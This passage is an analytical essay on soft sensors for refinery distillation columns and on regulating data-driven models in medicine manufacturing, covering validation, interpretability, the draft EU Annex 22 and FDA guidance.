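The first row is almost certainly a mistake. Principal component regression is linear regression restricted to a few combinations of the inputs, so it cannot fit the training data better than properly fitted linear regression does. Yet its training error was 0.240, while linear regression's was 1.007. On the test half, the linear model's average absolute error was 0.989, nearly the same as its root mean square error of 0.999, so almost every prediction was off by about the same amount. If the errors all had the same sign, subtracting the offset would reduce the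 root mean square error to √(0.999² − 0.989²), or about 0.14. The network's error would then be about half the linear model's, rather than a thirteenth.

Even that lead may not last into the following week, because the test records do not come after the training records. Kumar Pani split the data with the Kennard–Stone method. With this method, as with SPXY, the test samples tend to lie between the training samples. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) reports six minutes between readings, so the dataset covers only about ten days, and many test records must lie within minutes of a training record. Kumar Pani also used the error on the test half to choose the network's size and training method.

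Other studies split their data in time order. *Kernel Stochastic Configuration Networks for Nonlinear Regression* (2024) uses the first 1,000 records for training and tuning, and *Fuzzy Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks for Industrial Data Analytics* (2024) trains on the first 1,500. Both test on the rest. But the second study also gives its model the true butane value from the previous record, six minutes earlier, which the plant would not have received yet. Such inputs are common. A widely used design from Fortuna and colleagues has 13 inputs, four of which are earlier butane values, and *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) still builds 13 inputs from the same source.

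Butane changes slowly, so a model that repeated the last value could look accurate. The 2017 study therefore includes a control that predicts the average of recent values and ignores the temperatures, pressures and flows. A useful soft sensor has to be more accurate than this control. A realistic test would also withhold the latest eight butane values, since the delay in the study is 48 minutes. When the chromatograph is out for repair, models that rely on past values have to use their own estimates instead, and according to the textbook, the errors then accumulate quickly.

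### Models that build in process equations

Engineers can also start from the physics of distillation. The method that Küsel and colleagues used treats part of the column as a stack of *N* ideal trays, on each of which vapour and liquid reach equilibrium:

1. For each substance, divide its vapour pressure at the measured temperature by the column pressure. This gives *K*, the ratio of its share in the vapour to its share in the liquid.
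2. Calculate the ratio of vapour to liquid flow in the column.
3. Assume that *N* stays constant, and solve for the composition of the product.
4. Adjust *N* until the results match laboratory samples.

An engineer can follow every step of the physical model, but the constant *N* and the ideal trays are simplifications. A hybrid, or gray-box, model adds a part learned from data. In a parallel hybrid, this part predicts the physical model's error, and the prediction is added to the physical model's output. In a serial hybrid, it usually supplies an unmeasurable quantity that the equations need. In *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) write that a parallel correction can make a physical model much more accurate, but may not help when conditions differ greatly from those in training. If the form of the equations is wrong, they expect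 a serial hybrid to do no better than the physical model alone.

A physics-informed neural network uses the equations during training. For a tray *n* in a simplified column with constant flows, the amount of a substance has to balance:

*M* d*xₙ*/d*t* = *L*(*xₙ*₊₁ − *xₙ*) + *V*(*yₙ*₋₁ − *yₙ*)

*M* is the liquid on the tray, *L* and *V* are the liquid and vapour flows, and *x* and *y* are the substance's shares in the liquid and the vapour. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for violating such equations. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) applies this method to a column under changing conditions. It reports that the network reproduces the composition on every tray with high fidelity, and proposes using the network as a soft sensor. The column separates only two substances, whereas a debutanizer's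 feed contains many, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy in a refinery. The penalty rules out some impossible predictions but doesn't make the network's weights easier to interpret.

Another recent approach uses process knowledge only to choose the inputs. Chen, Li and Zio (2026), in *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, look for variables that affect the target, not just ones that correlate with it. To test whether reflux affects butane, for example, their method finds earlier moments when butane behaved as it does now, and averages the reflux at those moments. If the average follows the actual reflux, butane's history contains information about reflux, which the method treats as evidence of an effect. The method repeats this for different time delays. In two industrial cases, it reduced the error by about 9% on average compared with the best existing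 way of selecting inputs. A version that tries to exclude indirect effects cut the error in the worst scenario by a further 8%. An engineer can check the selected inputs and delays against the plant's layout, even if the model that uses them is opaque.

### What plants have used

Chemical and refining companies described 439 soft sensors in a 2009 survey reported in Kano and Ogawa's *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*.

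| Method | Distillation | Reaction | Polymerisation | All, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 256 | 32 | 4 | 293 |
| PLS | 41 | 43 | 8 | 93 |
| Physical model | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Just-in-time model | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Other linear regression | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Neural network | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Linear methods accounted for 89% of the soft sensors and neural networks for less than 1%, although neural networks had dominated the research literature since the mid-1990s. Kano and Ogawa explain that plants operate within a narrow range to make products to specification, and that a straight line is a good approximation within that range. Polymerisation is harder to model this way, and all three of the neural networks were in use in polymerisation plants.

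In *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology*, Kano (2023) recalls that many Japanese firms introduced neural networks in the 1990s and that most of these networks have since disappeared. Kano attributes this to linear models being accurate enough and complicated nonlinear ones being a nuisance to rebuild. Neither reason concerns understanding the model, so the survey is better evidence for simplicity than for interpretability.

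Engineers' complaints were mostly about upkeep too. The most common problem was accuracy that deteriorated as the process changed (29% of answers), followed by the burden of collecting data (22%) and of modelling (14%). Only 7% of answers cited difficulty in judging reliability. Catalysts lose activity and deposits build up in equipment, which changes the relationship between the inputs and the product, much as sensor drift does.

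The methods in use have changed somewhat since then. Kano describes the recent spread of Gaussian process regression and LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees, as remarkable. Lawrence and colleagues counted 534 publications on data-driven soft sensors from 2015 to 2023, only 13 of which reported use in a plant. Three of the 13 used PLS and the other ten used nonlinear methods, most often support vector machines. None used deep or recurrent networks, although 144 of the publications were about them. These 13 cases are weak evidence of how common each method is in plants, because plants have no reason to publish a routine regression. Lawrence and colleagues describe the usual practice as fitting a linear model first and trying something more complex only if the linear model is not accurate enough.

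### A stuck thermometer in a linear model

When a soft sensor's estimates are poor, engineers first check its inputs, and a linear model makes it easy to calculate the effect of a failed input. In an example with invented numbers, a model starts from a usual butane content of 1.00% and adds a contribution for each input's difference from its usual value. The feed becomes richer in butane and the bottom of the column cools from 150 to 146 °C, but the bottom thermometer is stuck at 150 °C.

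| Input | Usual value | True value | Coefficient | Correct contribution | Contribution with stuck thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom temperature | 150 °C | 146 °C | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Tray temperature | 90 °C | 88 °C | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Top pressure | 9.0 bar | 9.1 bar | +0.50 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Reflux flow | 40 m³/h | 42 m³/h | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Estimated butane | | | | 1.51% | 1.11% |

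The estimate's error is the coefficient times the thermometer's error, or −0.10 × 4 = −0.40 percentage points. If the limit is 1.3%, the controller takes no action while the column makes gasoline with too much butane.

When the chromatograph later reports 1.5%, an engineer can divide the gap of 0.4 by each coefficient to find how large an error in each instrument would explain it. The bottom thermometer would have to read 4 °C too high, the tray thermometer 8 °C too high, the pressure gauge 0.8 bar too low, or the flow meter 20 m³/h too high, which is half the usual flow. The bottom thermometer is a sensible one to check first, although the calculation doesn't prove which instrument failed.

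With a neural network, software could produce the same kind of list by varying each input, although the amounts would hold only near the current conditions. Monitoring the inputs would work better than either model's list. The threshold the textbook recommends for each input would miss this fault, because 150 °C is a normal reading. An alarm for a signal that has stopped fluctuating would catch it, perhaps before the chromatograph's result arrived, and so would a comparison with the second bottom thermometer. Neither check depends on the type of model.

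A second thermometer can make a linear model worse, however, because the two readings are collinear. Multiple regression might give them coefficients of +0.90 and −1.00. While both thermometers work, their combined effect is correct, at −0.10. But if the second one sticks 4 °C too high, the error is 4 percentage points, ten times as large as before. PLS would tend to split the effect into coefficients of about −0.05 each, which would reduce the error to 0.2 points. The inputs in the public debutanizer data are also collinear. In Kumar Pani's analysis, one of the seven independent combinations of inputs accounts for just 0.13% of their variation, so at least one input is nearly redundant.

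Checking the coefficients before installation could prevent this, because a positive coefficient for the bottom temperature makes no physical sense in this model. Torgashov and Skogestad (2019) go further by using a detailed distillation model to calculate a range of acceptable values for a soft sensor's coefficients. An analyst could also test whether a network's estimate falls when the bottom temperature rises, but would have to repeat the test across the operating range.

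### Deciding when to distrust the estimate

Kano and Ogawa warn that quality will suffer if operators "blindly" believe a soft sensor's estimates under conditions outside those it was built on. They call such models black boxes, but the warning applies to every model fitted only to data, including linear ones. The simplest check is to compare each estimate with the analyser's result when it arrives. A large difference means that the estimate, the analyser's result or both are wrong. A blocked sampling line, for example, can cause an analyser error.

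At an ethylene plant of the Japanese company Showa Denko, Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues, in *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring*, paired a PLS soft sensor with a system that monitors its validity. Such systems compress the inputs into a few components, reconstruct them as *x̂*, and calculate

*Q* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

*Q* is large when the inputs no longer vary together as they did in training, for example when the tray cools but the bottom thermometer's reading stays the same. Simple rules then help to decide whether the soft sensor or the chromatograph is at fault. Calculating *Q* requires only the inputs, so it could check a neural network's inputs equally well. Gaussian process regression is hard to interpret, but it provides its own warning because the standard deviation of its predictions grows when no training samples are near.

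None of these input checks would detect a catalyst that slowly loses activity while every temperature looks normal. Only new reference values can reveal the loss, whichever model the plant uses.

Adding alarms can also create problems. Kano and Ogawa cite the 1994 explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, which injured 26 people. Investigators found that the refinery had too many alarms and had prioritised them poorly. A plant that sets several alarms on each input to a black box has to make sure they don't distract operators from more urgent ones.

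### Retuning after the process changes

The most common repair hardly depends on the type of model. In bias updating, the plant adds a correction *c* to every estimate and adjusts it after each laboratory result:

new *c* = old *c* + α × (laboratory value − corrected estimate)

With α = 0.5, three results would shrink the stuck thermometer's error from 0.40 to 0.05, but this would also hide the fault. Once a technician replaced the thermometer, the estimate would be 0.35 points too high until further results brought the correction down. An engineer should therefore check for a failed input before letting the correction remove a sudden gap.

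An offset alone cannot correct for some changes. At another Showa Denko column, the laboratory measured the aromatic compounds in gasoline about once a day. Engineers there tested two methods on 300 days after the original data, a much stronger test than ten days of debutanizer records. The first method updated a PLS model daily, but its estimates were biased after the pressure of a compressor changed around day 100. The second, a just-in-time method, built a new local model for each estimate from past data with similar correlations among the variables. It reduced the error from 1.33 to 0.90 percentage points. An engineer can read each local linear model, but has no fixed formula to learn. According to Kano, several soft sensors of a related type built years earlier for a petrochemical plant were still running in 2023.

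In one direct comparison on a working debutaniser, the more interpretable model needed more upkeep. Botha and Craig (2021), in *An industrial implementation of a C4 hydrocarbon soft sensor*, installed two models, a random forest and one based on the distillation equations. Both performed well, but engineers had to refit only the equation-based model after maintenance. Botha and Craig note that the forest used more reliable measurements, so its advantage may come from its inputs rather than its form.

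### Whether operators will act on it

Operators can switch off a controller or ignore an estimate, so an accurate model is of little use if they don't trust it. Kano and Ogawa report that self-tuning controllers, which adjust their own settings, met with "a vague distrust of engineers and operators" because they were black boxes. Of 19 companies that answered the question, 17 did not use them. The controllers were also no better than simpler alternatives, which gave companies another reason to avoid them. Ahmad, Ayub and colleagues (2020), in *Gray-box Soft Sensors in Process Industry*, present hybrids as an answer to operators' concerns about both accuracy and intuitiveness.

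Operators can also distrust instruments that involve no black box. At Sasol, they did not rely on an analyser of the butane product because its readings were much lower than the laboratory's. Küsel and colleagues rescaled the readings to match. This suggests that agreement with a trusted reference matters a great deal to operators, and an opaque model can achieve that too. An experiment that gave operators two equally accurate models, one readable and one not, would show how much readability adds to their trust.

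Kano writes that staff at many plants build a soft sensor but never use it for control because they doubt its reliability. In the procedure Lawrence and colleagues describe, engineers first run the soft sensor alongside laboratory measurements for some time and correct its faults. They connect it to a controller and hand it over to the operators only if its estimates remain reasonable.

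## Quality decisions in medicine manufacturing

A refinery can run a soft sensor beside its chromatograph until the operators trust it, but a medicine factory also has to satisfy inspectors, who may ask years later why the company relied on a model when releasing a batch. Draft European rules from 2025 would allow a factory to use a fixed neural network for such a decision, but apparently not a linear model that keeps correcting itself.

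### A near-infrared probe in a blender

To make tablets, a manufacturer tumbles the drug with fillers such as lactose and presses the powder. If the drug is unevenly spread, some tablets contain too much and others too little. To check this, manufacturers traditionally stop the blender, take samples from several places with a hollow rod and analyse them by liquid chromatography. The rod disturbs the powder, and the results can take hours.

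Process analytical technology (PAT) means measuring materials during production and using the results to control the process. The FDA has encouraged it since 2004. To monitor a powder blend, a near-infrared probe shines light through a window in the blender's wall and records a spectrum each time the powder falls against the glass.

The simplest method needs no reference values. Software takes the last ten or so spectra, calculates the standard deviation at each wavelength, and averages the results. When this average settles at a low value, further mixing no longer changes the powder. But a blender loaded with half the intended drug would also pass. So would one with powder stuck to its window, because the spectra would hardly vary.

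A PLS model can instead estimate the drug content at each turn of the blender, as a percentage of the intended amount, and the company can compare the estimates with limits. In a 2003 draft guidance on powder blends, later withdrawn, the FDA proposed two limits for samples from at least ten places in the blender. Every result had to lie within 10 percentage points of the average, and the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, could be at most 5%.

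A model can pass a bad blend if it pulls its estimates towards the average, as the air-sensor model with a weight of 0.28 did. Suppose the true relative standard deviation is 6%, which should fail. The model reports only 0.7 of each departure from the target and adds a random error of 1.5 points. The apparent spread is then

√((0.7 × 6)² + 1.5²) = 4.5%

and the blend passes. An ordinary test might not reveal the fault. On well-mixed production samples with a spread of 2%, this model's RMSEP would be 1.6 points, compared with 1.5 for a model without the fault. A blend made with 80% of the intended drug would expose it immediately, because the model would read 86%.

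### Validating and updating the method

To validate a PLS method for this use, a company typically works through these steps:

1. Set the range the method must cover and the largest acceptable errors before testing.
2. Prepare blends well above and below the target. Vary moisture, particle size and filler supplier independently of the drug content, so that the model cannot use them as shortcuts.
3. Test the model on separate batches against chromatography, checking the bias and the slope as well as the RMSEP.
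4. Measure a blend without any drug, which should read close to zero if the method's range extends that far.
5. In production, reject spectra unlike those in the calibration set, for example with the *Q* statistic described earlier, and repeat the chromatography at intervals.

As with glucose and water, a model can estimate the amount of drug partly from the filler it displaces. Changing the proportions of two fillers while holding the amount of drug constant tests for this.

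When a new supplier's lactose shifts the readings, the company adds blends made with it to the calibration set, refits the model and tests it again before use. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), by IFPMA, the international federation of drug companies, points out that existing PAT guidelines cover this kind of maintenance, and that most current AI applications in manufacturing also use "locked" algorithms. It suggests that companies could agree on performance criteria with regulators in advance, then update a model as long as it still meets them.

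### Fixed models and self-updating ones

The proposed European rules are in *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates. The annex would join the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S and the European Commission consulted on it from 7 July to 7 October 2025. It was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had expected publication by the end of the year, its notes of a February meeting with industry show (EMA, 2026). But its inspectors' work plan, described in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, only commits them to giving the Commission a final text by then, so publication could come later.

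The draft covers critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It applies to any model trained on data rather than explicitly programmed. On a plain reading this includes PLS, because software fits its coefficients to data, although inspectors may not treat established PLS methods as AI.

The draft requires models to be static, meaning they do not adapt to new data during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. Models without these properties "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The excluded types include generative AI and large language models.

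| Model | Can a person follow its arithmetic? | Allowed in critical use under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| PLS with fixed coefficients | Yes | Yes, if it passes the tests |
| CNN with fixed weights | No | Yes, if it passes the tests |
| PLS that adjusts its offset after each laboratory result | Yes | No, on a strict reading |
| Large language model | No | No |

The third row describes the bias updating that chemical plants use routinely. A medicine company could still make the same correction by hand, under its procedure for approving changes. This is slower, but it would prevent automatic updating from hiding a fault, as it did with the stuck thermometer.

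### What the test data must show

Before testing a model, the company has to set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. For the blend, someone would therefore need to know how often the sampling rod and chromatography give a wrong result.

The test data should cover the full range of intended use, including rare variations and relevant subgroups such as sites or equipment. The company has to verify the reference values. It also has to document and justify any exclusions, such as outliers like those Mishra and Passos dropped from the mango tests.

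People who develop a model should never have had access to its test data. Where that is impossible, each should be paired with a colleague who has not seen the data. The company also has to record when and how many times it used the test data.

These rules do not clearly require a blocked test. A company must not test a model on physical objects it was trained on, but two samples from the same blend are different objects. The company could therefore split each blend's samples between training and testing, and a flexible model could learn the peculiarities of each batch. The draft also allows companies to collect the test data after training, which is better for a blend model because the test would then consist of new batches.

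### Explanations, confidence scores and human review

Under the draft, the system should record which features of the data contributed to each result during testing. The company should use techniques such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable, and someone must review the features before the company approves the test results. The draft sets no standard for how faithful or stable an explanation must be, and it does not require an explanation of every result in later production.

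A PLS model can meet this requirement exactly by listing each wavelength's contribution to an estimate. For a CNN, the company would have to rely on a post hoc explanation, and the earlier Raman studies showed how much these can change with the method or training run. A reviewer who sees a heat map highlight one of the drug's absorption bands may approve a network that actually responds to the filler, which absorbs at the same wavelengths. Running the network on the blend without drug would test for this better than the heat map does.

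The system should also log a confidence score for each test prediction where applicable. If the score is very low, the company should consider having the model report "undecided" instead of an answer. In its response to the consultation, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) proposed logging scores only for classification. Under that wording, a model that classifies a blend as acceptable would need a confidence score, but one that estimates its drug content would not. This seems a step backwards for spectroscopy, where a sample's distance from the calibration spectra can already serve as a warning that an estimate may be unreliable.

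Human review can partly replace testing when a model only advises an operator. A company that has tested such a model less thoroughly has to monitor the operator's performance like any other manual process and keep records. Depending on the risk, this may mean reviewing every output. Such a review would add little for a near-infrared probe, because an operator cannot tell from a spectrum whether the estimate is right.

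A case in Pharmaceutical Online shows another limit of reviewing results one by one. The consultant Sachin Bhandari advised a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that the tool had never rated one site's problems above medium. The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory for sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool gave a low or medium rating, even to some problems that should have been rated high.

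### The US approach

The American counterpart is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from January 2025. It covers models that produce information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Instead of excluding types of model, the FDA proposes that companies match the evidence to the risk:

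1. State the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define its context of use, meaning its exact role and what other evidence will be available.
3. Assess the model's risk, which depends on its influence on the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan, document the results and any deviations, and decide whether the model is adequate.

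The FDA's own list has seven steps because it divides the last of these into three. One of the FDA's examples is a camera system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could harm patients, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model is not the only safeguard.

If the laboratory will still test the finished tablets, a wrong blend reading from the probe may waste a batch, but faulty tablets are less likely to reach patients. If the reading replaces those tests, the model has much more influence and needs stronger evidence, whether it is PLS or a neural network.

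*Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the FDA received more than 100 comments, including questions about who is responsible when an outside vendor supplies the model. In January 2026, the FDA and EMA published ten joint principles, which *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) summarises as a risk-based approach over a product's whole life. IFPMA notes that the principles do not specifically address manufacturing.

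More specific guidance may follow. The FDA's drug centre planned to issue guidance on AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing in 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*). It later added a document on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing to its plans (RAPS, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). But turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of this work uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*. The documents may also use a different term, because an executive order now has US agencies write "Super Intelligence" for AI (FDA, 2026).

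### Interpretable, explained or only tested

Neither draft requires an inherently interpretable model. The EU draft requires a tested model and, for critical uses, a reviewed record of which inputs drove its test results. The US draft requires evidence in proportion to risk. The FDA acknowledges that it can be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and asks companies to describe how they built and tested the model, which they could do without making its workings understandable.

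EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023, finalised in 2024) comes closest to a preference for interpretable models in manufacturing. EMA prefers transparent models but accepts a black box if the developer shows that transparent ones perform unsatisfactorily. This resembles Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well. However, EMA's paper covers the whole life of a medicine, from discovery onwards, and Annex 22 contains no such comparison between transparent and black-box models.

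Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. IFPMA argues that interpretability "might be sufficient" in manufacturing and that explainability may not be needed. It uses "explainability" to mean understanding why a system made a decision, and "interpretability" to mean understanding what the output signifies in context. A black box that reports "94% of the intended drug" would be interpretable in this sense as long as staff knew what the number meant. IFPMA is therefore asking for less than the draft requires, although a reader familiar with Rudin's use of "interpretability" might think it was asking for more.

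### Industry's objections and the replies

ISPE mainly objected to the exclusion of self-updating and probabilistic models. It wanted companies to be allowed to use them in critical applications if a risk assessment justifies it. It also argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude, and pointed to international guidance with three levels of impact. In several line-by-line comments, it asked regulators to state what they want without prescribing how to do it, for instance by removing the detailed rules on who may see the test data. The eight pages contain no specific objection to the section on explanations.

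IFPMA also calls the draft prescriptive and warns that regulators may hold digital systems to a higher standard than people. That warning is reasonable for the vials, because a fair comparison requires measuring how many defects human inspectors miss. Bhandari reads the draft's rule against any drop in performance as requiring that measurement.

The debate has focused on language models. Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector whose team is revising the draft, described three options in December 2025: keep the exclusion, allow these models with human review, or allow them with technical safeguards. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, reports that Alstrup doubts people can review large volumes of output effectively, because they become less vigilant when a system is usually right. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that language models would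 also conflict with other clauses. For example, nobody can prove that test data were absent from a training set whose contents are unknown. That problem hardly arises for a blend model that a company builds from its own spectra.

At the February meeting, regulators told industry that they had no position yet on its requests and that very detailed rules might not be feasible. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact on quality and patient safety instead of by its type (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). EMA then invited experts to a workshop on 30 June. One question in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* announcement was whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models whatever the safeguards.

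A change to impact-based rules could also permit automatic updating for the blend probe where the laboratory still tests the tablets, and restrict it where no later check would reveal an error. Alstrup's group has considered similar wording, which would focus on uses where the impact is high and errors are hard to detect.

### Investigating a doubtful batch

Readable models have their clearest advantage when something goes wrong. In an example with invented numbers, a PLS model usually reads close to 100% but gives 94% for a new batch. An investigator multiplies each coefficient by the difference between this batch's average spectrum and the usual one, and adds up the results by region:

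| Part of the spectrum | Change in the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Drug's band near 1660 nm | −0.4 |
| Water's band near 1930 nm | −5.3 |
| Everything else | −0.3 |
| Total | −6.0 |

Most of the drop comes from the water band, so a damp filler is a more likely cause than missing drug. In a good calibration, water's effect in that band would largely cancel against its effects elsewhere in the spectrum. Here it does not, which suggests more moisture than the calibration blends contained.

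If a moisture test then finds 2 percentage points more water than usual, the reading is about 3 points too low for each extra point of water. The company can use its moisture records to estimate which earlier batches also had readings that were too low. With a network, the effect might not be proportional, so the company would have to rerun the stored spectra or prepare new blends at several moisture levels.

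The table is not enough to clear the batch, however. A company that wants to sell the batch has an incentive to accept any plausible reason for a low reading, and it can find many in a readable model. Only chromatography can show whether the drug is there. If it is, the model was wrong, whichever type the company used.

Secrecy can hinder an auditor more than complexity does. Alstrup described an inspection of a company's clinical trials which found that a critical electronic system had not been validated. The company had accepted its cloud vendor's assurances, and the vendor refused to deal with the auditors. This delayed a product's approval by four months. Under Annex 22, a company would have to hold and review a model's documentation even if a supplier had trained the model.

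### Deep learning on the inspection line

The best-documented use of deep learning near batch release is the visual inspection of injectable drugs. Some jurisdictions require companies to inspect every filled container. According to IFPMA, conventional image-processing algorithms often reject many good containers, and deep networks can reduce these false rejects and the manual inspection that follows them.

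Suppose a batch has 100,000 vials, 100 of them defective, and both kinds of software catch 98 of those. If the conventional algorithm wrongly rejects 5% of the good vials and the network 1%, inspectors have to recheck about 5,100 vials with the algorithm and 1,100 with the network. IFPMA claims that networks reduce this rechecking, not that they find defects simpler software misses. But a manufacturer with fewer false rejects can make the system more sensitive, which can help it catch more defects.

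A person can check a rejected vial by holding it up to the light. Defects that the network misses are more dangerous, and testing for them is laborious because defective vials are rare. To be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than 1% of cracked vials, a company would have to test it on about 300 cracked vials with no misses. It would need about 300 more for each other type of defect.

IFPMA's examples do not include a deep network that reads the spectrum of a tablet blend. A company using one would have fewer ways to catch the network's mistakes than it would on the inspection line, because nobody can tell by looking at white powder whether it contains 94% or 100% of the intended drug.
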